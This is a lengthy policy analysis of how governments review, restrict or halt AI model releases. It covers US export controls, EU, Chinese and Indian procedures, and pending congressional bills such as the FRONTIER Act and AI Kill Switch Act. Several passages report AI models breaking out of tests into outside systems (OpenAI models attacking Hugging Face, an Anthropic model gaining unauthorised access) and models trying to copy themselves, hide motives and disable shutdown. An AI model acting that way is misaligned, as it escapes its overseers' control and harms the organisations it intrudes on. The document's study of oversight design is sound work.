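Officials relaxed the controls for several reasons, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, which undermined the purpose of the controls most directly, since a foreign intelligence service that could not buy an American product could buy a similar one elsewhere. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were also losing sales, online shopping needed secure payments,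 a majority of House members had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules, and the government faced the lawsuits over encryption and free speech.

The current version of the exception, in section 740.17 of the export regulations, has the most useful deadline of any of these procedures. When a product needs review, the company submits technical details to BIS and may ship to most private customers after 30 days unless BIS objects, whereas a telecom applicant has to wait for an answer. For many ordinary products, companies now classify the software themselves and send BIS a yearly report.

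BIS can extend the 30-day deadline by putting a request on hold to get more information or to make sure it classifies the product correctly, because days on hold do not count. It can also ask for more technical details after the 30 days are over. Even so, the 30 days start when a company submits its request and keep running unless officials put it on hold.

### AI chips, from letters to rules and back to letters

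On 26 August 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell the A100 and H100, its leading AI chips, to China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales in one quarter. AMD received a similar demand. Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS published a rule that covered every company selling chips above set levels of computing speed and data transfer. This was the fastest of the conversions, and it shows that officials can restrict sales by letter while they write a general rule.

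The new rule soon lost its usefulness because Nvidia designed the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to fall below the limit. BIS changed its measurements in October 2023 to cover the A800 and similar chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Nvidia saw this as ordinary compliance with a published threshold, but to the government it meant that China could keep buying chips nearly as useful as the banned ones.

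In April 2025 officials again used a letter to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. AMD said its own charges could reach $800 million. In July both companies said the government had told them it would grant licences after all. In August Trump announced that they would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales, a payment that no published rule had mentioned.

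The government reversed its position within about three months, but Nvidia could not recover all of its losses. A 1995 executive order generally gives agencies 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president. It sets no deadline for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to justify, renew or withdraw a letter requiring a company to get a licence, so the company cannot count on officials to reconsider that requirement.

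### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued its latest chip rule in November 2026. Many Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips in other countries, which the existing controls on shipping chips to China did not stop. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

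BIS regulates the sale of the chips, so it does not have to argue that remote use is itself an export. That argument is the weak point in the June order against Anthropic. A similar approach would not work well for Fable 5, because Anthropic did not need to ship anything to its foreign customers.

A published rule can surprise companies almost as much as a letter. BIS filed this one for public inspection on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Data centres already serving the affected customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the industry had expected only some of the changes, and that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

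It is unclear who was in charge. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The news site Nextgov described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Officials seem to have written the rule under the pressure of events, as they did the June letter.

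### The rule that lasted four months

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a published rule may not last. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and BIS described its controls on chips and model weights as necessary to protect national security. Four months later BIS abandoned the rule, and Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

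Removing the text of the AI Diffusion Rule took much longer. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft that was apparently meant to remove parts of the rule, but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The November chip rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control list entry for model weights, after 18 months in which the requirements remained published but BIS did not enforce them. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this time which parts were still valid, since some of them had restated older guidance.

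The regulations therefore still contained the entry for model weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. BIS has now removed the entry, so it would need to write a new one to control weights through the list.

The rule also shows that a repeal can open other gaps. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule's entry for model weights had supported a presumption against renting certain computing services to Chinese AI developers. That restriction seemed to end when Commerce abandoned the rule. The November rule is meant to close much the same gap by controlling the chips.

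Deadlines set by statute have lasted better. Congress has changed the CFIUS timetable since 1988, but no president has been able to drop it by telling staff to ignore it. A regulation on model releases could give developers a predictable process within months, but they would have to expect the next administration to reconsider it. Export control rules are exempt from public comment, so such a regulation can be issued and replaced equally quickly.

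### What made the deadlines hold

The procedures differ most in who starts the clock and what happens when a company hears nothing.

| Review | Start of the clock | Ways it can run over | If officials miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | When the committee accepts a notice, normally within 10 business days | Refiling, a 15-day extension in extraordinary cases, and funding lapses | The company has no safe harbour, and officials can still act |
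| Team Telecom | When the chair decides the answers are complete | Unlimited preliminary questions and extensions for unanswered ones | The agencies explain the delay, and the FCC keeps waiting |
| Encryption exception | When the company submits its request | BIS puts the request on hold | The company can ship to most private customers |
| Letters on AI chips | No clock | The letter stays in force until BIS changes it | There is no deadline to miss |

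CFIUS has a better record than Team Telecom partly because it has a deadline for the step before the review. In 2025 it took an average of 3.4 business days to accept a formal notice. Team Telecom had no such deadline, and its applicants commonly waited two to four months before their 120-day review began. Reviews of AI models could become longer in the same way if officials can ask unlimited questions before the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 begins.

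A hypothetical developer that expects a 30-day review can use these cases to estimate how long it might really wait:

| What happens | Days until an answer |
|---|---|
| The clock starts on submission and does not stop | 30 |
| Preliminary questions stretch the review in the same proportion as at Team Telecom | 45 to 60 |
| The developer withdraws on day 30 and refiles once | 60 |
| A 43-day government shutdown interrupts the review | 73 |

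Any of the delays would be longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was offline. They would harm a developer differently, because customers lose less when a launch is late than when a product they rely on disappears. But at the earlier example's $10 million a day, a shutdown would add $430 million to the cost of a review meant to give the developer certainty. A law could exempt the reviewers from furloughs, or let the developer release its model when the agency has no staff to examine it.

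Congress requires CFIUS to publish the number of refilings in an annual report, which is how Clifford Chance could count them. The report must also give average waiting times and explain long delays in accepting notices. Outsiders have no such figures for the August framework.

### Which features suit AI models

CFIUS has the most developed procedure, but its timetable is too slow for AI model releases. A factory or patent changes little while officials review its sale, and the buyer and seller can plan for the wait in their contract. A frontier model might lose its lead over competitors in 90 days. In a refiled CFIUS case lasting 180 days, the developer might replace the model before officials reached a decision.

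The CFIUS safe harbour carries over better, but needs a change. CFIUS can promise not to reopen a deal because the facts mostly stay fixed, but researchers may find a new jailbreak in a model weeks after its release. A developer could be protected from any order based on evidence that reviewers already had. Officials could still act on a new finding, but would have to show that it was new. This protection would have made the June order harder to justify if, as Anthropic says, the bypass exposed only abilities that the government could already find in other models.

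Team Telecom is the closest match to the present AI framework, so its record is discouraging. Both rest on an executive order, involve several security agencies and give companies no rights in court. Team Telecom at least has published deadlines and a published text. Its agencies also have an advantage that an AI reviewer lacks, because a company cannot operate until the FCC issues a licence. An AI developer can legally launch without an answer, so officials may be tempted to resort to threats if a review runs late.

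The encryption exception is probably the best template for a routine review. It applies to software, lets officials examine a product before it spreads, and allows the company to proceed unless they object. Companies can also classify well-understood products themselves, which reduces the work. Similarly, Plotinsky has proposed a 30-day short filing for Team Telecom applicants that seem to pose little risk. A developer could use such a filing for a small update to a model that officials have already reviewed, so the agency could spend its time on the few models with new abilities.

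The comparison with encryption has limits. A key's length is easy to state, but testers may disagree about how well a model can hack, and the answer can change when the model has better tools. The political lesson is also uncertain. Commerce relaxed encryption controls after officials could no longer do much to keep the technology from foreigners. If Chinese open models catch up with American ones, the case for relaxing controls on AI will likewise become stronger. But officials might reply that strong encryption mainly protects people's data, whereas a model that finds software flaws can also be used directly in attacks.

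Of these cases, the chip rules were the fastest to take shape but the least stable. BIS turned its 2022 letters into a general rule in six weeks, which suggests that Commerce could have published criteria for AI models by August 2026 if it had wanted to. A statute could require this by making any letter lapse after a set period unless the agency proposed a rule for all similar models. Rasser also wants any new review agency to be properly funded, and the CFIUS shutdowns are a good reason for that.

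Chip thresholds lasted about a year before BIS had to rewrite them, even though engineers can measure a chip's speed precisely and new designs take years to develop. A threshold for AI models would probably need more frequent changes. The H20 case is more worrying for developers, because Nvidia designed the chip to meet the published limits and still received a letter. If Congress writes a procedure for AI but leaves BIS free to send letters outside it, a developer could still lose its market days after passing the review.

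## How the European Union, China and India handle the same decision

European officials can take an AI model off the market but do not approve it before launch. Chinese officials must approve a public AI service before it launches. India told developers to get permission for untested models in March 2024 and dropped the requirement two weeks later.

| | European Union | China | India's advisory of 1 March 2024 |
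|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| When | After release | Before public launch, and afterwards | Before public launch |
| On what ground | A breach of the AI Act or a risk on an EU-wide scale | Mainly prohibited content, plus rules on data and security | The model is "under-testing" or "unreliable", with no definition |
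| Officials' deadline | None for finishing an investigation | None in the 2023 rules | None |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the EU's courts | General administrative law | None stated |

### From an information request to a recall

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, must also test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate whether a model exceeds this threshold, whereas the American threshold is classified. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how well a model can hack, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

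The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can begin by requesting documents under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92.

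The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such tests work. Officials can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and any access the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging when an evaluation must stay confidential. The EU has published its procedure while keeping particular tests secret, which is roughly what critics of the American framework want.

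After testing a model, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall does not require such a finding and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Recall is therefore the most drastic measure but has the vaguest standard, and the Act does not specify what would trigger it.

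Under Article 101, a developer that ignores one of these requests or refuses access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

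Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93. His view that fines are the office's strongest power is more persuasive, because none of these articles lets officials shut down servers outside the EU.

### Emergency bans and the right to reply

The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Officials must first identify an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that it appears, on first examination, to have done so.

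The second condition would matter in a case like Fable 5. A jailbreak isn't in itself a breach, so the Commission would still have to find a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce the risk. Lutnick, by contrast, did not need to allege that Anthropic had broken any rule.

A developer normally gets to respond before officials impose a measure. Article 94 of the AI Act applies the procedural rights in an older product safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Officials must give the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it and allow at least 10 working days for a reply. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

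If Commerce had been working under the EU rules on 12 June, Anthropic would ordinarily have had until 26 June to respond, the day Lutnick eased the ban. Officials would almost certainly have called the case urgent, so the models might still have gone offline that night. But Anthropic would have received the exact grounds in writing and had a right to a prompt review. It would not have received an end date, because the rules do not say how long an emergency ban can last. They also do not define "promptly" for the review.

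A court might strike down the emergency power. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of a technology trade group, argued during the consultation that the AI Act allows such bans only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission kept the power. It based the regulation on two clauses of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers withdrawing a model, but that article lets it request a withdrawal, and it is unclear whether this includes ordering one. CCIA Europe also complained that developers would have no right to be heard, which seems a weaker objection because Article 94 gives them that right.

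The process for fines is slower. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The answer can be no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer also receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, except for officials' internal papers.

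According to Recital 169 of the AI Act, the EU's courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Their review is much broader than the review American courts can give an export control letter. It may not be any faster, since a lawsuit does not suspend a decision unless the judges order it.

Under this procedure, a developer knows roughly what will happen once a case begins but has little idea when it will end. The Commission has no deadline for completing an evaluation or an investigation. It has five years to impose a fine, and that period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting documents, up to a limit of about ten years. It can also reopen a closed case, for example if a model's risks change significantly.

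### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission first acted in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It has since focused on OpenAI, because of the Hugging Face break-in, and on Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

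OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on security, officials want to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

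Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The European process has so far been far slower than the American one. Staffing may be part of the reason. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

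The companies may have a complete defence, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. Scannell told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service.

A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission would not police testing as such, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It has also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it will decide case by case.

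The internal-use argument has some support from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model for its own use. But Apollo says the Act does not cover experimentation and training before any deployment, so its reading supports the Commission only if the companies were already using the models internally.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the attack on Hugging Face, though a real company was the target, seems not to count as such testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended its models to attack Hugging Face. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better case. The Commission's best answer is to appeal to the Act's purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns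 on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

Either way, developers can't yet tell from the Act's published steps where the Commission's authority begins, which was one of the first questions a real incident raised. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible and thinks the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

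### China's approval before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Because a developer has to complete the process before launch, it is in effect a licence application, though Chinese officials call it a filing or registration.

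The developer tests its own model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national office decides. Some of the criteria are public and exact. In *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Of at least 500 more questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

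The process is less predictable than these numbers make it look. A developer that scores 96% on its own list still doesn't know what officials will ask. Much of the test concerns political content, including whether answers uphold "core socialist values", and reviewers can easily disagree about that. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reports that one company in Hangzhou failed its first review without a clear reason. Its staff asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

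The CAC has approved many services. It had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It also lets local offices handle a simpler registration for apps that run on a model it has already approved, and 105 apps had used this route by the end of 2024. The published totals don't include rejections, withdrawn applications or average waits, so a developer can't use them to estimate its chances of approval.

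Individual cases suggest that waits can be long. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later, partly because officials were still writing the rules. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up an application by Apple and Alibaba for AI features on Chinese iPhones because of trade tensions with the United States. If that is right, a developer could meet every published requirement and still wait for reasons unrelated to its model.

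Under China's 2023 rules, officials can order a provider to correct or suspend a service even after it has been approved. The rules create no special appeal. A company could use China's general procedures for challenging officials, but it would be suing the agency whose approval it needs for its next product.

A slow review by the CAC therefore hurts the developer, whose model stays off the market, while a slow review by the Commission leaves the model on sale and the public exposed to any risk it carries. Review before launch is easier to justify for published weights, which nobody can recall, than for hosted models. But the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public inside China, so they don't clearly stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights for users abroad. They also exempt development and internal use, much as the EU does.

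China may soon put more of this into law. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026). Developers can't plan around the announcement yet, because the government listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without enacting one.

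### India's two-week permission rule

India's attempt to control AI model releases began in February 2024, when a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law over Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory saying they needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It gave them 15 days to report on what they had done to comply.

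The advisory did not say what made a model unreliable, how to apply for permission or how long officials would take. Since every language model makes mistakes, the demand could have covered all of them. Investors and start-up founders publicly attacked it within days. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, wrote on X that it applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups, although the text made no such distinction. He also conceded that the advisory was not legally binding.

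The ministry issued a replacement on 15 March, a day before the compliance reports were due. It dropped the requirements to get permission and submit reports, but still told platforms to label unreliable models so that users would know the models' answers might be wrong.

Like the June order against Anthropic, the advisory was a reaction to one incident and had doubtful legal force. But critics in India could quickly read it and point to its undefined words and missing procedure, and the ministry removed the part they objected to most. Companies and researchers can't criticise the American framework in the same detail because it hasn't been published.

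The ministry could withdraw its demand for permission in two weeks because it had never made the requirement law, and it could issue another just as easily. The informal measure also left unsettled whether the ministry had the power to demand permission, since no court ruled on it. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of writing a separate AI statute.

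One of those laws, the Information Technology Act, already gives officials a binding power that could probably be used to block a hosted model. Section 69A lets the government block websites and apps on grounds such as national security and public order, and officials used it against TikTok in 2020. In an emergency they can block a service immediately, but under rules from 2009 they must bring the case before a review committee within 48 hours.

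## What the bills in Congress would fix in law

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on when the government can hold back an AI model. Members have introduced bills that would let officials test models, stop their release or order them switched off, and three senators are drafting another. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would do the most to set a fixed process, because it would set deadlines for emergency orders and restrict officials' use of other powers.

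### Where each proposal stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, eight days before the order against Anthropic. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and fine them up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would also write CAISI into law and have it license private auditors. Neither article mentions a power to block a release.

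On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. Obernolte's office (2026) says they had developed it as part of the wider draft. The bill does contain an emergency power. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later step.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Kill-switch legislation was still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

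In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill but not published a text. In early September, Semafor called the bill the only viable option before 2027. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

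Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on 29 September to pass a bill that would have made federal review of frontier models mandatory. He used a procedure that requires every senator's consent, and one Republican objected. Warner said he would keep pushing, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). His earlier bill, July's Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding.

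Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would have to turn it into a bill before it could become law.

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The president was also still opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

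| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Act | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models from developers with revenue above $500 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company hosts them and earns at least $500 million a year from them | Models that do well at tasks posing serious security or safety risks | The most advanced models; no definition published |
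| Who decides | CAISI licenses auditors; no blocking power reported | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | The NSA tests, but nobody can refuse a release | The federal government; the agency is unsettled |
| Legal test for blocking | None reported | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred | None | The model is unsafe; exact test unpublished |
| Time limits | None reported | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None on the order; 5 days to answer a company's petition | Access 21 days before release | Unpublished |
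| Remedies short of a ban | Audits and fines | Limits on particular users, uses or channels; corrective action | Any proportionate step, such as suspending accounts | Voluntary guidance from the NSA | Proof that the developer took reasonable steps |
| Court review | None reported | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | Silent on disputes over test results | A challenge in federal court |
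| Publication duties | Safety plans, and reports before release | The same, plus audit results; officials publish final orders | None for orders; officials report to Congress | A public registry of models | Unpublished |
| Effect on state law | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Silent, except that it shields companies' submissions from state records laws | None reported | Overrides state AI laws; extent unpublished |

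### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

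Before acting, the secretary would normally have to notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, he would have to explain why in writing and, promptly after acting, give the developer a chance to fix the problem. He could then issue a provisional order. The order would have to describe the problem "with reasonable particularity", give the preliminary basis for the order, set out any fix that would remove the danger and state what would end the restriction.

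The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to give the developer all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The text makes no exception for classified evidence, so the developer would get more information than *Ralls* requires. Security agencies would probably try to add such an exception.

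A provisional order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. To keep the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it without limit if he made a new finding each time. The developer could ask him at any time to lift an order, and he would have to answer within 14 days.

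This procedure would supply most of what the June letter to Anthropic lacked. But no court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A developer that thought an order was retaliation might have to wait up to 45 days to see a judge. That delay is hard to reconcile with the prompt court decision that the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*. The hearing would not fully make up for it, because the secretary who issued the order would also choose the hearing officer.

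The word "imminent" also limits officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm. Officials could therefore argue that a model carries a present risk even if nobody expects an attack soon. A judge might reject that reading because it would make "imminent" nearly meaningless, but the definition gives it reasonable support.

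The bill would give officials an incentive not to publish their testing methods. If the secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, he must apply them and attach the results to his finding. If he hasn't, he can skip the technical assessment, and the bill doesn't require him to publish any.

### Why the Kill Switch Act would usually act later

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". This is narrower than Lieu's public description of the bill as a way to slow or stop a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

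Some of these incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Others need not hurt anyone, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill could therefore work as an early response to a model that is out of control, but it is poorly suited to cases where a person misuses a model that is following instructions.

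The definition also leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Congressman Lieu's *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) opens its case with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, an attack that began in a structured test. The exclusion could lead to the same dispute as the AI Act's research exemption. Lieu could avoid that by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches an outside system.

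After an incident, the secretary could order anything "proportionate", from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. A company could petition him within 48 hours, but the petition would fail automatically if he did not answer within five days. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order, which is much faster than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no standard for the judges to apply. Officials would have to report their determination to Congress, but they would not have to give the company their reasons.

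A company would have 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for a law meant for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A separate bill from Moran would give companies seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

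### Objections to a mandatory off switch

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users. Lieu compares this to emergency stops in factories and subways and cites polling in which 86% of voters supported the requirement.

A common doubt is whether the kill switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that advanced models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. This is a stronger reason to test the switch often and keep it outside any system the model can reach than to have no switch.

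The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". A mandatory switch could create dangers of its own, because an attacker who gained control of it, or an official acting on bad evidence, could turn off a model that thousands of companies depend on. The bill partly addresses this by directing Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an older model, but it sets no security standard for the switch itself.

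The requirement may change little for hosted models, since Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours without such a law. It would do even less for published weights, because the bill's initial definition covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. Homeland Security could change that definition by rule.

### Who should test the models

The senators negotiating the Senate draft disagree most about who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar says any deal must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

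Warner's Secure AI Act would have the NSA review models. A developer would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it, and a board based at NIST would design the evaluations that determine which models qualify. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability and can handle classified evidence. But outsiders could see little of its work, and King & Spalding points out that the bill does not specify how a company would take part in a classified review.

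The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on private firms, which it calls independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The firm would assess the developer, including its internal use of models, at least every six months, and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, favours a competitive market of verifiers.

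A market for verifiers could bring in testers whom the government would struggle to hire. It could also lead developers to choose lenient verifiers, since each picks and pays its own. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report on the verifiers' independence. Commerce would also have to revoke a verifier's licence in some cases where a model the firm had verified proved unsafe. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

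Industry critics object to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the sponsors' earlier draft, the Washington Examiner reports. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups instead asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

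Commerce oversaw the testers, signed the order, and never published its evaluation. In June, a recent report from a private verifier would have given Congress or a judge something to compare with the government's account. The FRONTIER Act would require a redacted version of each report to be public within 30 days, but it would leave the final decision with the commerce secretary, who could overrule his own AI security chief.

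### Before release or only afterwards

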